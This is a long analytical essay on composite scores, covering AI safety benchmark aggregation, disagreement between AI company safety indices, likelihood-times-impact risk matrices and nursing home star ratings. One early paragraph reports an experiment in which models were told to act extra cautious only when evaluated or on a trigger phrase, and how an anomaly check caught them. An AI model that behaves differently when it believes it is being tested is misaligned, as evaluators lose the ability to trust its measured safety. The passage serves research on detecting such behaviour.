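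A simple average can rank a useless program above a careful model. A program that refuses everything would score 100 on each of the five refusal benchmarks and 0 on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalizes wrongful refusals, for an average of 83. A careful model that scores 80 on all six would rank below it. The builder can fix this by giving OR-Bench-Hard more weight, but then she has to decide how much a wrongly refused question matters compared with a harmful answer, and she can't derive that from the data.

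A composite of these eight benchmarks can still be very repeatable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only 25 prompts, each chosen according to the model's earlier answers, to rank models in nearly the same order as the full composite (a rank correlation of 0.92). This shows that the total is stable for this set of tests, but it could still be a mixture of separate abilities. Saving prompts is also a weak reason to publish one number, since three fixed tests of 25 prompts each recovered the rankings on the three separate abilities with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89, using less than 2% of the prompts.

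Adding up results also discards evidence about whether the total can be trusted. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either only on their weakest category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. Such a model can have an ordinary total but an unusual pattern of answers, passing hard prompts while failing easier ones. A check for unusual patterns caught 90% and 97% of these runs, respectively, but also flagged 10% of honest models. It caught only 35% of runs when the instruction applied to every prompt, and a model trained to deceive its testers might be harder to catch than one following a simple instruction.

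### Inside a single benchmark

An indicator within a composite score can itself combine different measurements. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, audited HELM Safety, which the Future of Life Institute uses as one of its indicators of current harms. Four of the five datasets in HELM Safety could plausibly measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them, the 81 models audited passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, so those datasets barely distinguish the models. Only the fourth, HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, had enough variation to study.

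Stewart and colleagues then tested whether one underlying ability could explain which AI models passed which of HarmBench's 398 usable items. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and compared their predictions for the hidden results. A standard formula with one ability gave the true outcome a probability of about 62% on average (a geometric mean, calculated from the published error scores). The best one-ability formula, which also allowed for lucky passes, reached 72%. A formula with three abilities reached 77%, a modest improvement, but the three abilities are easy to interpret: refusing direct requests, refusing requests buried in a longer context, and declining to reproduce copyrighted text. There is no obvious reason why a model that reliably declines to reproduce song lyrics should also be good at refusing to help with malware.

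Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can rank models by overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. But they argue that a buyer can't infer from a higher score that a model is safer in the respect she cares about. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) likewise starts by treating safety benchmarks as tests of different harms rather than of one competence.

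### How reliable a composite is

A score that mixes different properties might still be a dependable guide if models kept their rankings when the tests changed. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tried to measure how far they do by testing six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three kinds of *scaffold*, software that wraps a model in extra steps, such as splitting a question among several copies of it. The study has 60,112 scored answers.

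The *generalizability coefficient* expresses how far the models' composite scores reflect lasting differences between them:

G = V(models) ÷ (V(models) + V(error))

V(models) is the variance the models' average scores would have if they were tested on every benchmark and scaffold of this kind. V(error) is the extra variance from using only these four benchmarks and four scaffolds. If G is 1, the models would keep their relative positions on a new set of tests, and if G is 0, their positions would depend entirely on which tests the researcher happened to choose.

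Gringras estimates G at 0.251 and the variance between models, V(models), at about 0.00069, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Together, these imply an error of about 4.5 points, so the noise from the choice of tests is larger than the differences between models that the composite is supposed to measure.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The thousands of answers don't help much, because G depends on how much models differ, and only five models had complete data. Even if the true scores of five models were known exactly, the 95% interval for the variance in the wider population would run from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the sample variance, under the usual assumption that scores follow a bell curve. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, and a method that can use the sixth model gives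 0.37, but both intervals still start at zero.

The figure has also changed since Gringras first published it. In his earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, he reported 62,808 observations and a G of 0.000, with an interval up to 0.752, and called separate reporting a mathematical necessity. The October 2026 revision excludes some data and makes the weaker claim that the study can't show either that a composite is reliable enough for model release decisions or that its reliability is zero. Other researchers have cited the older result as near-zero generalizability, so readers will still encounter it secondhand.

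The weaker claim seems right for this set of benchmarks. Bias, sycophancy and excessive refusal are different problems, so nobody should expect a composite of four such tests to be very stable. Gringras estimates that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to 0.51, still below the 0.7 or so that test designers usually want. A composite of closely related tests could reach a much higher G with fewer benchmarks.

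Gringras's data also include a misleading total. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest overall rate of safe answers, 89.2%, compared with 80.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Gemini's figure leaves out sycophancy, on which the other models did far worse than on anything else. In the earlier version of the data, Gemini gave a non-sycophantic answer only 6% of the time when asked directly, the lowest rate of the six models. If Gringras had kept a result like that, Gemini would have fallen behind Opus.

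Question format can also affect safety scores. When Gringras removed the multiple-choice options from the sycophancy items and let models answer freely, measured safety rose by 19.6 points. Part of the increase may come from the scoring, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge graded the free ones. A reader comparing two published sycophancy scores needs to know which format each tester used.

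### The same answers under different scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) isolated the effect of scoring. They split each of five benchmarks into its prompts and its *scorer*, which is the AI judge, its instructions, and its threshold for calling an answer unsafe. All five benchmarks draw their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. They paired every set of prompts with every scorer, which gave 25 versions of the test, and ran 13 open models on all of them. Each model answered each prompt once, so the five scorers judged identical text.

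Five scorers judged the same answers to prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark. The benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of the answers as unsafe, while the other four marked about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12%. The strictest scorer counts almost any answer as a failure, while the most lenient requires specific harmful detail. Neither definition is absurd, but a director who reads "97% unsafe" in one report and "12% unsafe" in another is unlikely to guess that both describe the same answers.

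In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, changing the scorer affected the measured unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for prompts. The pattern held for 8 of the 13 models. They call it suggestive rather than conclusive because their sample is small.

Scorers that differ only in severity would still rank the models in the same order. To check this, Khan and Hadfield-Menell dropped the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which fails nearly every model, and compared rankings across the remaining 20 versions. Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest models, and two models deliberately modified to remove their refusals always ranked among the four least safe. The order in between was much less consistent. The seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5 had rank standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6, against at most 0.8 for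 the six most stable models. One model adapted for finance by its developers moved across nine of the 13 places, depending on the test.

Ranks are more stable at the ends than in the middle partly because a model at the end can only move in one direction, while models in the middle are often so close that a tiny change reorders them. The sample also included models that someone had made unsafe on purpose, which any test ought to catch. Buyers are usually deciding between two or three respectable products in the middle, rather than between the safest model on the market and one with its safeguards removed. A composite score can help them rule out the worst candidates, but a difference of a few places among the rest is weak evidence, and they would do better to compare those models on the tests closest to their intended use.

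Agreement between benchmarks also varies by type of harm. Their rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud, but only 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Two benchmarks can define "privacy" quite differently. One scorer might penalise any explanation of how data breaches expose people, while another penalises only instructions.

### Two indices of the same nine companies

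Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the Future of Life Institute's index and EuroSafeAI's agree on the order of their nine companies:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. xAI ranks seventh in the institute's index and third in EuroSafeAI's, so it adds 4² = 16 to the sum of d². Meta adds 9, Google DeepMind 4, Z.ai 1 and the other five companies nothing. The sum is 30, so ρ = 1 − 180 ÷ 720 = 0.75.

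The fairly good overall agreement between the two indices comes entirely from the top and bottom of the rankings. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI first and second, and DeepSeek and Mistral eighth and ninth. For the five companies in between, the rank correlation is −0.5. The indices disagree about which company is ahead in seven of the 36 possible pairs, and all seven are among the ten pairs formed by the middle five. Five companies are too few to conclude that the indices tend to rank the middle companies in opposite orders, but a reader who uses one index to choose between, say, Meta and Z.ai gets little support from the other.

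The institute mainly assesses company practices and EuroSafeAI assesses model behaviour, which is a good but incomplete explanation for why their rankings differ. One of the institute's six domains, current harms, includes model behaviour, and four of its nine indicators are safety benchmarks. If the difference in subject were the full explanation, this domain should match EuroSafeAI's ranking better than the institute's overall score does. Without xAI, it does match better across the other eight companies, with a correlation of 0.93 compared with 0.88 for the overall score. But xAI got an F for current harms as well, and including it lowers the domain's correlation to 0.64. The domain also counts safety incidents, privacy and military use, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI failed on the benchmarks or on something else.

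xAI's third place is also less solid than it looks. It leads Z.ai by only 0.3 points out of 100 in the overview that Emmerson and colleagues publish, which seems to use worst-case scores. Averaging their ordinary scores for each company's two models puts Z.ai third, with 81.3, and xAI fourth, with 79.4.

### Three sources of disagreement

Investors have dealt with this problem for longer. Several agencies sell ratings of how companies perform on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, and the ratings often conflict. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six of these agencies and found correlations between their ratings of 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 shared categories, which let them separate three reasons why two ratings of the same company might differ:

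- *Scope*: one agency counts lobbying and the other leaves it out.
- *Measurement*: both agencies rate labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at lawsuits.
- *Weight*: both agencies use the same results but give them different importance.

Most of the disagreement (56%) came from measurement, meaning that the agencies judged a company's performance on the same subject differently. Scope accounted for 38%, and the weight each agency gave to subjects such as climate or governance accounted for only 6%.

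The ESG percentages may not apply to AI, because the ESG agencies were all trying to rate roughly the same thing. The two AI indices set out to rate different things, so scope probably explains a larger share of their disagreement. The categories still apply well, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment shows how much measurement can contribute to disagreement even when the benchmarks start from similar policies.

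Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that viewed a company favourably in one category tended to do so in others. The institute's index could have the same problem, since a reviewer who grades a company in several domains may let an impression from one influence the grade in the next. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, and readers can't tell from the published averages how much of that lead comes from consistent performance and how much from a generally good opinion of the company.

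Defenders of composite scores can reply that disagreement between raters isn't a defect when they are answering different questions. An investor worried about lawsuits and a hospital choosing a chatbot should rank companies differently, and forcing their indices to agree would make both less useful. This is a good reply to disagreement over scope and weight, provided that each builder states the question clearly. It also means that nobody should average the two indices to get a more objective result, because the average would answer neither question. The reply is less convincing when the disagreement is over measurement. If two benchmarks are both presented as privacy ratings but rank the models almost independently, at least one of them isn't measuring what most readers would understand by "privacy".

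### Evidence that rankings can be stable

Weights matter little when companies rank similarly on every component of a composite, as they do in some AI safety composites. The nine companies EuroSafeAI scores rank in much the same order in each of its four risk categories, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98 for every pair of categories. Anthropic has the highest score in all four and Mistral the lowest, so no choice of positive weights could change who comes first or last. In 31 of the 36 pairs of companies, the company that is ahead overall is ahead in every category. Weights can change the order only in the other five pairs: OpenAI and xAI, OpenAI and Z.ai, xAI and Z.ai, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, and Meta and DeepSeek.

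Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, found a similar result for a benchmark of how well AI models use financial software tools. They rated 13 models with nine measures, then recalculated the ranking by leaving out each measure in turn, balancing the groups of measures, and replacing the average with a median. Kendall's tau with the published ranking never fell below 0.974, which means that at most one of the 78 pairs of models changed places. The order was stable even though some measures conflict with the overall ranking. For example, the model that came last had perfect scores for efficiency because it hardly used the tools.

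The ATLAS benchmark of long texts adds to this encouraging evidence, since its ranking barely changed when any one ability was left out, but there still isn't much of it. FinTrace and ATLAS both rate capability, and strong models tend to be strong at most things, but safety has built-in conflicts, such as between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. EuroSafeAI's four categories avoid that conflict because none of them covers excessive refusal. Adding excessive refusal as a fifth category could put many of the 31 settled pairs in doubt.

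Scores within one index can also agree because of how the index measures them. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested whether scores agreed more when different benchmarks measured the same harm or when one benchmark measured different harms. For six of ten types of harm, scores from the same benchmark agreed more. One benchmark's scores for privacy and fraud, for instance, shared a judge and a threshold, which may have made the models look more consistent than they were. EuroSafeAI likewise uses the same two AI judges for much of its grading and the same kinds of rewritten prompt in all four categories. This may explain some of the agreement between its categories, and testing the companies with other judges and prompts would show how much.

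A ranking that stays the same when the weights change may still be easy to rig. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to include in training to take first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, a capability benchmark with 24 tasks, the median model needed 13 tasks under a plain average and 22 under the *mean win rate*, which is the share of rivals a model beats on each task, averaged across tasks. The drawback of win rates for safety is that they ignore the size of differences. A model that gives slightly more dangerous answers than its rival loses the comparison by as much as one that gives ten times as many.

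## Likelihood-times-impact scores and coloured risk matrices

The composite score in a company's risk register is much simpler than a public index. It has only two indicators, likelihood and impact, and staff usually estimate both. This simplicity makes it easy to see what happens to the estimates when someone combines them into a score.

### From two ratings to a colour

Suppose a bank is about to put an AI chatbot on its website. Its risk manager lists the hazards and rates each from 1 to 5 for likelihood over the next year and from 1 to 5 for impact. Her likelihood levels stand for 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, and her impact levels for losses of $10,000, $100,000, $1 million, $10 million and $1 billion. She multiplies the two ratings and colours the result green up to 4, amber from 5 to 12 and red from 15 up. The table below gives every possible score, with the expected loss (the probability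 times the loss) in brackets.

| Likelihood | Impact 1: $10,000 | Impact 2: $100,000 | Impact 3: $1 million | Impact 4: $10 million | Impact 5: $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: 60% | 5 ($6,000) | 10 ($60,000) | 15 ($600,000) | 20 ($6 million) | 25 ($600 million) |
| 4: 20% | 4 ($2,000) | 8 ($20,000) | 12 ($200,000) | 16 ($2 million) | 20 ($200 million) |
| 3: 5% | 3 ($500) | 6 ($5,000) | 9 ($50,000) | 12 ($500,000) | 15 ($50 million) |
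| 2: 1% | 2 ($100) | 4 ($1,000) | 6 ($10,000) | 8 ($100,000) | 10 ($10 million) |
| 1: 0.1% | 1 ($10) | 2 ($100) | 3 ($1,000) | 4 ($10,000) | 5 ($1 million) |

The chatbot will probably misquote some fees, which would cost about $100,000 in refunds, so the manager rates that hazard 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact. A flaw that exposed customers' accounts is unlikely but could cost $1 billion, so she rates it 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Both hazards score 10 and are coloured amber, although the expected loss is $60,000 for the misquoted fees and $10 million for the exposed accounts.

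The ratings are *ordinal*, meaning that they give an order but not the distances between levels. In this scheme, a likelihood rated 4 is 20 times as high as one rated 2, not twice as high. The product of two ordinal ratings has no fixed meaning because it depends on labels that the manager could have chosen differently. If she had numbered her impact levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, they would still be in the right order, but the account flaw would score 20 and move from below to above a hazard rated (4, 3), which scores 12 either way.

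Multiplying the ratings can misrepresent expected loss even when the levels are evenly spaced. Suppose each level of likelihood and of impact is five times the one below it. Expected loss is then proportional to 5^(L+I), where L and I are the two ratings, so the manager should add the ratings instead of multiplying them. Hazards rated (3, 3) and (1, 5) would have the same expected loss, but their products are 9 and 5.

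Multiplication is also needed for only a third of the comparisons. The table's 25 cells form 300 pairs, and in 200 of them one hazard is at least as high on both ratings, so they can be ranked without a formula. In the other 100 pairs, one hazard is more likely and the other more damaging. The product puts 65 of these in the right order and 21 in the wrong order. It ties 11 pairs that have different expected losses, and in the remaining three the expected losses are equal.

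In 16 of the 21 wrong pairs, the hazard that ranks too low is one that could cost $1 billion. A 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion scores 5 and a 60% chance of losing $1 million scores 15, although the first has the larger expected loss. This happens partly because the top impact level is a hundred times the one below it, and a scheme with smaller jumps would produce fewer of these errors. But if losing $1 billion would bankrupt the bank, the bank should give that loss even more weight than its expected value, which makes the low score harder to defend.

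### Cox's results

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such errors follow from the mathematics of the grid. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, as with the bank's two amber hazards (*range compression*), or give the smaller of two risks the higher rating (*rank reversal*).

A matrix with two levels on each axis is enough to show both. In this example, likelihood and impact each run from 0 to 1, and the boundary between low and high is 0.5. Hazards that are high on both are red, those low on both are green, and the rest are amber. Every red hazard has a likelihood times impact of at least 0.25 and every green hazard has at most 0.25, so a red hazard is never a smaller risk than a green one. An amber hazard can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so it may be worse than a red one or milder than a green one. If hazards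 are spread evenly over the grid, only one random pair in eight consists of a red and a green. Cox concluded that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs, perhaps under 10%. The bank's table looks better than that because it treats each level as a single value instead of a range.

A matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, so that the more damaging hazards are also the rarer ones. Suppose all the hazards in the two-by-two matrix lie on the line

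likelihood = 0.75 − impact

A hazard with an impact of 0.1 then has a likelihood of 0.65 and a risk of 0.065, and is rated amber. A hazard with an impact and likelihood of 0.375 is rated green, although its risk is 0.14, more than twice as high. Along this line, every amber hazard has a risk below 0.125 and every green hazard has a risk above it. A manager who always dealt with amber hazards before green ones would put the smaller risk first every time, and would do better by choosing at random.

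Negative correlation doesn't always have such a drastic effect, because the effect also depends on where the hazards fall relative to the boundaries. But negative correlation is common, since organisations tend to fix or abandon anything that fails both often and badly. AI systems plausibly fit this pattern too, making small factual errors every day and causing disasters very rarely. On the bank's table, expected losses rise from $6,000 to $1 million along the diagonal from (5, 1) to (1, 5), but the scores run 5, 8, 9, 8, 5, so the largest and smallest of these risks tie for the lowest score.

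Cox also showed that if every red cell is to hold larger risks than every green cell, no cell in the lowest likelihood band or the lowest impact band can be red, because those bands reach down to zero. A company that colours its rarest catastrophes red is therefore not using colour to show likelihood times impact. That may be a sensible policy, but the company's directors need to know about it.

### When a matrix is good enough

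Defenders of risk matrices reply that a matrix is meant to sort hazards roughly and get people talking about them, and that these criticisms wrongly treat it as a calculator. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes two uses. Risk managers often use a matrix to think through what could happen and what they might do about it. In other cases, they use it to pass their assessment to somebody else, who then has to weigh the hazards.

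The defence works well when the colour only decides what people discuss first. If the people in the room know that "impact 5" means a billion-dollar loss, they can correct a bad score during the discussion. The defence works badly when a board divides a budget by colour without seeing the estimates behind the chart, because the directors then rely on the comparisons that the matrix gets wrong.

The chipmaker NVIDIA's risk assessment process is a good example of rough sorting. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the process, which begins by rating a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy. The model's category is the highest of the three ratings, not their product. Each category has a definite consequence. A model in category 4 needs approval from a business unit leader, and one in category 5 needs approval from an independent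 committee. The scheme can still put a model in the wrong category, but using it doesn't require assuming that a 4 is twice as risky as a 2.

A narrower defence is that products of ratings can compare options fairly if everyone uses the same scoring guide. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) takes this position on safety checks in radiotherapy, where experts rate each possible failure and combine the ratings into a risk number. It treats these numbers as comparative indices, not absolute risks. A shared guide makes scores more consistent between assessors, but it doesn't ensure that the ranking is right. The bank's manager used one guide throughout, and her products still put 21 pairs in the wrong order.

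### How well people read a matrix

Even a sound risk matrix is useful only if people can read it. Sutherland and colleagues tested whether they can in two preregistered online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants saw one or two hypothetical flood risks, either placed on a five-by-five grid or described in a short text. The likelihood levels came from the UK's National Risk Register, in which each level covers probabilities about five times higher than the level below it.

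All participants answered two sets of questions. In the easy set, they read off a rating or said which of two risks was more likely. In the 18 harder questions, they had to understand the uneven steps to compare risks, for example when deciding which of two flood-prevention measures had reduced a risk's likelihood more.

The first experiment, with 1,426 people, compared a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, and plain text. Average scores on the harder questions, out of 18, were 7.60 for the standard matrix, 7.20 for the square-celled matrix, 7.75 for the logarithmic matrix and 7.21 for text. Only the logarithmic matrix did significantly better than text, by about half a question.

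The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the numbers on the axes. Some participants saw levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups read that each level was five times the previous one. The explanation of the levels appeared either in a separate key or on the axes (within the text, for the text version).

| Labels | Where the explanation appeared | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
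|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The geometric labels raised the average from 7.61 to 10.39, by far the largest effect in either experiment. Some of that gain was almost automatic, because a reader can see from the labels 5 and 125 that one risk is 25 times as likely as another. But the labels still helped a good deal when Sutherland and colleagues left out the questions about such ratios (the effect size *f* was 0.34, compared with 0.41 for all the questions).

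The grid mattered much less than the labels. With geometric labels and a separate key, people who read text scored slightly higher on the harder questions than those who saw either matrix. When Sutherland and colleagues included the easy questions, the two matrix groups averaged 14.0 and 14.3 out of 24, while the text group averaged 12.9. A company that wants its directors to compare hazards accurately would probably gain more from changing the labels than from redrawing the chart.

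Geometric labels have some drawbacks. They made people very slightly worse at the easy questions, and 42% of participants preferred the familiar 1 to 5 labels, while 35% preferred the geometric ones. Sutherland and colleagues also acknowledge that a number such as 625 can make a rough judgement look precise. This is a problem for AI hazards, where often nobody has shown that one level of impact is five times as bad as another.

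The experiments are weaker evidence about directors than about the public, because a real register may show dozens of hazards and directors may know the format well. In the second experiment, participants who already knew risk matrices did comparatively well with the standard design, but they were a minority, and Sutherland and colleagues call for more work on them. Professional training doesn't remove the difficulty, though. In a survey that Sutherland and colleagues cite, 56% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales, compared with 93% for ordinary scales. Even with the best design in the experiments, people got about seven of 18 answers wrong.

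### The pull of a colour boundary

Neither experiment used coloured cells, which are standard in company registers. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication in Cambridge tested the effect of colour in two separate randomised studies. Participants chose between ways of reducing a risk or said how much they would pay for a reduction. The researchers expected people to overvalue a reduction that moved a risk into a different colour, because people tend to remember the gist of a chart ("it's red") better than its exact values.

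The results supported that prediction. Sutherland and Protopopescu, in *Which risk should I fix?*, a summary of the Centre's work, report that people favoured moving a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most. They add that such people are also the most likely to use risk matrices. They advise leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. The Centre's researchers describe the evidence as preliminary. It counts against assuming that a finance director's skill with numbers will protect her from the bias, but it is too weak to show that a coloured chart will mislead a board.

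The bank's table shows how expensive this bias could be. Reducing the likelihood of a hazard rated (5, 3) by one level turns it from red to amber and cuts the expected loss by $400,000. The same one-level reduction for a hazard rated (4, 5) cuts the expected loss by $150 million but leaves the hazard red. If the two measures cost the same, the second is better value. Even without any bias, a manager whose bonus depends on the number of red cells has a reason to choose the first. Letter grades have similar boundaries, but a risk matrix makes people more likely to act on individual cells.

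### Scoring AI hazards by multiplication

*CORTEX*, the proposed scoring system for 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities, tries to improve on the plain product. It converts likelihood L and impact I, each rated up to 5, with a curve that in the published scores works out as

U = 1 − e^(−0.12 × L × I)

U makes up 35% of the final score. The rest comes from five ratings of the setting, such as how much regulation applies and how much risk remains after safeguards.

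These additions don't change the ranking within a single system. For a general-purpose assistant, all 29 groups get the same five ratings, which add 0.4375 to every score. The curve also preserves the order of the products, so the final ranking is the ranking by L × I. Six groups, including prompt injection (5, 4) and leaks of personal data (4, 5), tie at 0.756.

The curve dampens the most serious combinations, although *CORTEX* presents it as a way to amplify them. Increasing the product from 0 to 5 raises the final score by 0.157, while increasing it from 20 to 25 raises the score by only 0.014. Possible scores for this assistant range from 0.438 to 0.770, so even a hazard with a likelihood rating of zero gets more than half the maximum. A director who saw only 0.438 could easily take it for a moderate risk.

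A more basic problem is that the likelihood ratings depend on how many incidents of each type people have reported to the AI Incident Database, relative to other types. These reports are real evidence about common failures, but they reveal little about a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Feedback loop abuse has three recorded incidents and gets a likelihood of 0, so its likelihood-times-impact score is 0 despite an impact rating of 4. *CORTEX* also runs 10,000 simulations to show uncertainty, but it varies each likelihood by up to 10% of its value either way, so a likelihood of 0 stays at 0 in every run.

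NVIDIA uses multiplication in the second, more detailed stage of its process. Simkin and colleagues score each hazard from 1 to 64 with the formula

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other four parts is 0.5, 1 or 2. Hazards that are hard to detect or predict get higher values. The first bracket is meant to measure severity, but it leaves out how much harm the hazard does and how many people it affects. An accidentally deleted photograph and a sudden death are both instantaneous and permanent, so both get the maximum severity of 4.

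The framework includes a sample entry in which a disinformation hazard's score falls from 49 to 5 after three controls: blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of requests and adding a hidden watermark. The formula cannot produce 49, because its two highest possible scores are 64 and 48. If the 49 is meant to be 48, the score could fall to 5 only if the controls cut frequency from the highest level to the lowest. The entry is a template, not a real assessment, but it is the framework's only worked example of a score.

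SaferAI criticised the same entry on other grounds in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It found no explanation of how NVIDIA arrives at the component ratings, why the risk falls from 49 to 5, or why 5 would be acceptable. It also found no stated risk tolerance, and suggested that NVIDIA could easily set a maximum score for risk after controls. SaferAI would prefer a limit in concrete terms, such as a given probability of a given number of deaths. It gave NVIDIA some credit for breaking severity into parts and for considering whether anyone would notice a hazard.

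Simkin and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism, arguing that the exact size of an individual risk score offers little insight and that comparing relative levels across models and types of risk is far more valuable. But products of ordinal ratings are weakest for relative comparisons, since a different set of labels could change which hazard scores higher. It would be safer to use the scores as a record of how a team rated each component than as a ranking.

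Safety benchmarks have begun to use similar formulas. *SciHazard* (2026), which tests models on dangerous scientific requests, scores each response as

S = H × R × (E + N) ÷ 8

H is the severity of the request, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it doesn't. E and N, each from 1 to 4, rate how usable the answer is and how much new risk it adds. Multiplying by R makes sense, because a model that refuses gives no harmful help. But multiplying H by (E + N) ÷ 8 can give different answers the same score. An answer with the lowest E and N ratings to a request of the highest severity scores 5 × 2 ÷ 8 = 1.25, and so does an answer to a level 2 request if its E and N ratings add up to 5 (2 × 5 ÷ 8). The ratings don't contain the scientific facts needed to tell whether those two answers are equally dangerous.

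### Replacing estimates with observable facts

Better inputs could make all these scores more trustworthy, whatever the formula. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) argue that teams have strong reasons to rate their own systems as low-risk, because a high rating can delay a launch or require extra spending. They propose a list of 64 observable factors to support the usual ratings. To judge how likely a biased decision is, for example, an assessor asks whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the application is new, how diverse the affected population is and how often bias incidents have occurred before.

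The rule of thumb starts each rating at 1 and adds a point for every relevant factor. If a system has many users and its data are both very sensitive and very valuable, three factors apply, so the impact of a leak is rated at least 4. An executive can check each of those facts, which she can't do with a colleague's feeling that the impact is "about a 4". If the team writes the factors down, an auditor can also see later whether it overlooked any.

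Counting factors also has weaknesses. Each factor adds the same amount, however serious it is, and a rating can't rise above 5. As in any composite score, the same thing can be counted twice when factors are closely related. Murphy and Matthews treat the rule as a guide that assessors can adjust, which is sensible but brings back some subjective judgement.

The suggested final calculation still multiplies the ratings:

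Risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

If an assessor rates the controls 5, the risk score is zero, even for a hazard rated 5 for both likelihood and impact. With controls rated 4, the same hazard scores 5. Raising the control rating from 4 to 5 therefore removes all the remaining risk from the score, although no safeguard works perfectly. A team that wants a low score can focus on arguing for that one rating. Murphy and Matthews say that organisations still need to test whether the framework leads to better assessments and fewer incidents. The list of factors could be useful even without the formula, because a board could see which factors apply to a system and ask about them.

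## Evidence that simple summaries help non-specialists choose

A flawed score can still help people choose if they would otherwise ignore the evidence behind it. The fullest test of this comes from American nursing homes. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, published detailed quality measures for the homes for years before it added a simple summary, so researchers could compare how people chose with and without one.

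### Nursing homes before and after the stars

Medicare's Nursing Home Compare website started publishing clinical measures in 2002, such as the share of residents with pressure sores. By 2008 it listed 19 of them, along with inspection results and staffing levels. In December 2008 Medicare added an overall rating of one to five stars for each home and kept the detailed information on the site.

Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016), in *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings*, studied 2.3 million admissions to 16,147 nursing homes between 2005 and 2010. Good homes might have attracted more residents anyway, so the researchers worked out how many stars each home would have had before the ratings existed. They found that the link between stars and admissions grew stronger once people could see the stars. One-star homes typically lost 8% of their market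 share and five-star homes gained 6.4%, with little change for the homes in between. These are relative changes, so a one-star home that used to take 10% of local admissions would now take 9.2%.

The detailed measures had been public for six years and stayed public, so the summary is the most likely cause of the change. But the earlier study has no control group, as Perraillon, Konetzka and colleagues (2019) point out in *Consumer Response To Composite Ratings Of Nursing Home Quality*. Two of the earlier study's three researchers also worked on the 2019 paper. A three-star home could also gain residents from worse homes and lose as many to better ones, which would leave its total unchanged and hide both effects.

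Perraillon and colleagues avoided these problems by using the way Medicare awards stars. Medicare ranks the homes in each state by their inspection results. The best 10% get five stars, the worst 20% get one, and the rest split equally into four, three and two. A home ranked 33% of the way down its state's list therefore starts with four stars, and one ranked 34% of the way down starts with three. Medicare then adds or removes a star for very good or bad staffing, and another for very good or bad clinical measures. Homes could not aim to land just above a threshold, because Medicare had not published the formula and each home's rank depended on all the others. Whether a home close to a threshold got the extra star was therefore nearly a matter of luck.

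The main comparison was limited to homes that were within three percentile points of a threshold and whose staffing and clinical measures had not changed their stars. A third star raised admissions over the following six months by 3.6%, a fourth by 4.7% and a fifth by 2.1%, though the last figure is only weakly significant. A second star made no difference. For a home with 180 admissions a year, the fourth star meant about nine more. The effects were larger in homes with spare beds, where a third star raised admissions by 7.1%.

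These estimates are somewhat fragile, so their direction is more believable than their exact size. When Perraillon and colleagues included the homes whose star ratings had changed, each effect fell below 2%. When they widened the comparison to six percentile points on either side, the effects of the third and fourth stars almost vanished.

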